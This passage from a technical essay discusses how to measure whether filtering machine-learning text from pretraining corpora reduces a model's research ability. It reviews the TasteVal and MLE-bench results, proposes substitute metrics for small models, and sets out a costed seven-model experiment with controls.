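Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measure such delays directly. They test how well a model designs experiments and interprets the results, on eight unpublished tasks such as choosing pretraining data. The model under test proposes each experiment, and a second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. Each attempt has a budget of 40 hours on one H100 chip. The score is a ratio:

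compute multiplier = expert's compute ÷ model's compute to reach the same score

If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, and compared models against the best human attempt on each task. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months.

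These tasks are simpler than real research because each comes with a fast and reliable measure of progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld that measure on four tasks, the multiplier of the earlier Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four tasks are too few to rule out chance. They also classified 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. None of these, and none of the experts' submissions, contained a component new to the literature. Most of the better submissions combined published methods. This is mildly encouraging for a research cap, because a filter removes published methods from the corpus.

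TasteVal could distinguish a loss of research judgement from a loss of programming ability, because the model under test directs a separate coding model instead of writing the code itself. But it would need two changes. For a closed-book test, the testers would have to switch off the tested model's internet access. They would also have to make the coding model follow instructions literally or use a filtered model for the coding as well, because a coding model trained on machine learning material could turn a vague request into a competent experiment by filling in sensible settings.

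### Open-ended questions

In all of these tests, someone has already decided what counts as progress. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents without that help. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use, plus GPU time, to answer them. The papers' original authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

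The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, and had given up their most ambitious goals within ten hours. They responded to criticism by adding caveats instead of changing the design. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar results.

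The graders knew an AI had written the papers and may have favored their own approach. The sample was only two projects, and stronger models have come out since. Still, the result shows why knowledge and research ability need separate tests. These agents used unfiltered models, understood the questions and proposed directions much like the authors' own, yet still failed, so a developer would learn nothing about the filter if a filtered model failed in the same way.

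### Why a small experiment may show nothing

The same problem affects the easier benchmarks when the models are small. On MLE-bench, OpenAI lists a medal rate of 8.6% for GPT-4o and 3.3% for Llama 3.1 405B, which won no medals in the hardest group of competitions. Llama has almost 60 times as many parameters as the biothreat models, which have 6.9 billion. Suppose an unfiltered model of that size has a medal rate of 1%, and filtering cuts this to 0.5%. In three attempts at each of the 75 competitions, the unfiltered model would win about two medals and the filtered model about one. Chance alone could easily explain that difference, even though filtering had halved the ability.

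TasteVal has a similar floor. Every run that scores below the expert's first submission gets the same multiplier, so Jaffe and Sherburn had to compare older models with GPT-4 instead.

*MLE-World* (2026) recommends measuring an agent by its average percentile on the human leaderboard rather than its medal rate. In a competition to find cacti in aerial photographs, a score of 0.99996 out of 1 beats about 88% of teams but wins no medal, because 150 teams have perfect scores. Percentiles are a finer scale than medals, so they would reveal small losses in a model that can already produce valid predictions, but not in one that never finishes a working program.

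Small models can do better than this. *MLExpert* (2026) reports that Nex-N2.5-mini, which has 35 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion for each token, won medals in 47% of attempts at the 22 easier competitions. But the models in academic filtering experiments get far less training than modern commercial models. *Alignment Pretraining* notes that its 6.9-billion-parameter models lack the tool use and long-context reasoning that agent tests require.

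### Substitutes for small models

Loss on unseen papers and code can distinguish even between very weak models, and a developer can convert it into a compute slowdown. The papers should postdate the training corpus so that no copies are in it. However, loss also rises when a model merely lacks the vocabulary. The developer could rewrite some passages in plain mathematical language and measure the loss on both versions. If filtering raises the loss on the original but hardly changes it on the rewrite, the model has mostly lost the terminology. For code, the developer could hide the body of a function, have the model fill it in, and run the result to test whether it works.

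Another substitute is a set of questions that range from easy, such as the effect of a larger learning rate, to hard, such as the likely cause of a failure on thousands of chips. For any given model, some questions should then be neither trivial nor impossible. Questions about the outcomes of experiments come closest to research. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models descriptions of 1,173 real experiments, along with earlier results from the same project, and asked them to predict each experiment's score. Predicting the previous score again gives an error of 0.608 on their scale, and random variation between runs keeps the error from falling below about 0.211. The best models have closed about half that gap, but progress has been slow, and a small model might do no better than repeating the previous score.

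In an easier version, the model would judge which of two changes to a program lowers the program's error more. The developer would need many such pairs. TASTE, Anthropic's test of research judgement, has 92 pairs of research proposals, enough to measure a model's accuracy only to within about 10 percentage points. Reliably detecting a 5-point difference between two models could take about 1,600 pairs.

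Scaling fits measure the slowdown at three or four model sizes and extend the trend to a larger model. Using public models to work out which MLE-bench score corresponds to a given loss on machine learning papers is unreliable, because knowledge of machine learning and general ability rise together in ordinary models, and a filter is meant to separate them. A filtered model might predict machine learning papers as badly as a much smaller model but still program far better, so its real score could be well above the prediction.

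### A workable experiment

The experiment below would use models with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion training tokens, the size that O'Brien and colleagues and Tice and colleagues used. The developer would train seven of them:

- two on the unfiltered corpus, with different random starting points
- four with cut-offs at tiers 1, 2, 3 and 4
- one control, with as much random technical text removed as the tier 3 cut removes

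The control text would come from subjects such as physics, biology and web programming, with the same mix of papers, tutorials and code as the machine learning text. All the filtered corpora would get the same kind of replacement text. The effect of losing machine learning in particular is then:

effect = control's score − filtered model's score

If the unfiltered model scores 60%, the control 57% and the filtered model 45%, 12 of the 15 lost points come from removing machine learning text and the other 3 from removing technical text of any kind. The second unfiltered model gives a rough idea of how much scores vary by chance, which Tice and colleagues could not measure because repeat runs cost too much.

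The midtraining data should include plenty of machine learning papers and code, as the biothreat experiments included extra science. The developer should train one unfiltered model first and stop if it can't do well on the tests.

Every model would take the same tests in closed-book and open-book forms. In the closed-book form, the model would get only the problem, which could be a question, a pair of experiments to compare, or a short training program to repair. Half the problems would use the field's terms, and the other half would describe the same situations in plain language. In the open-book form, the model would also get a relevant paper. Replacing that paper with an unrelated one of similar length would show whether a long prompt alone changes the score. Tice and colleagues extended their models' context to 16,384 tokens, which is enough for many papers but not all.

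Reading the paper helps unfiltered models too, so the developer should compare the gap between the two models with and without the paper. Suppose the unfiltered control scores 57% without the paper and 68% with it, and the filtered model scores 45% and 64%. The gap shrinks from 12 points to 4, so access to the paper makes up for two thirds of the filtered model's deficit.

For the relearning test, the developer would train each model further on 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion tokens of the removed text, and separately on the same amounts of physics text. The physics runs would show how much any extra technical training helps. Fixing the amounts in advance makes the models comparable, and trying four training settings at each amount makes it less likely that the developer mistakes the effect of poor settings for resistance to relearning.

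### What it would cost

*Alignment Pretraining* puts one full run at about 20,000 H100-hours, and Jaffe and Sherburn price an H100-hour at $2.50, so each model would cost about $50,000. If the amount of training data shrinks in proportion to the model, halving the model's size cuts the compute to a quarter. Three smaller models, with about 3.4, 1.7 and 0.9 billion parameters, would therefore take about 6,560 H100-hours in total. At those sizes, the developer can afford a separate control for every cut-off, for nine corpora in total.

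| Part | H100-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Seven models with 6.9 billion parameters | 140,000 | $350,000 |
| Three smaller sizes on nine corpora | 59,000 | $147,500 |
| Further training | 2,300 | $5,750 |
| Total | 201,300 | $503,250 |

The total is close to the $476,000 compute contract that covered the biothreat pretraining runs. It excludes the cost of staff, corpus labelling and test writing. A smaller version with one unfiltered model, the tier 3 cut and its control would need 60,000 hours of pretraining, or $150,000.

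Testing research agents would take more compute. Suppose a developer trained a model that uses 3 billion parameters per token, as Nex-N2.5-mini does, on 20 trillion tokens. By the earlier rule for training compute, each run would need about 16 times as much compute as a 6.9-billion-parameter run, or roughly $800,000. An unfiltered model, a filtered one and a control would cost about $2.4 million, which is a lot for a university group but little for a company that already spends far more on a single product model. Before attempting MLE-bench, all three models would also need the same agent training, on ordinary software tasks with the machine learning ones removed.
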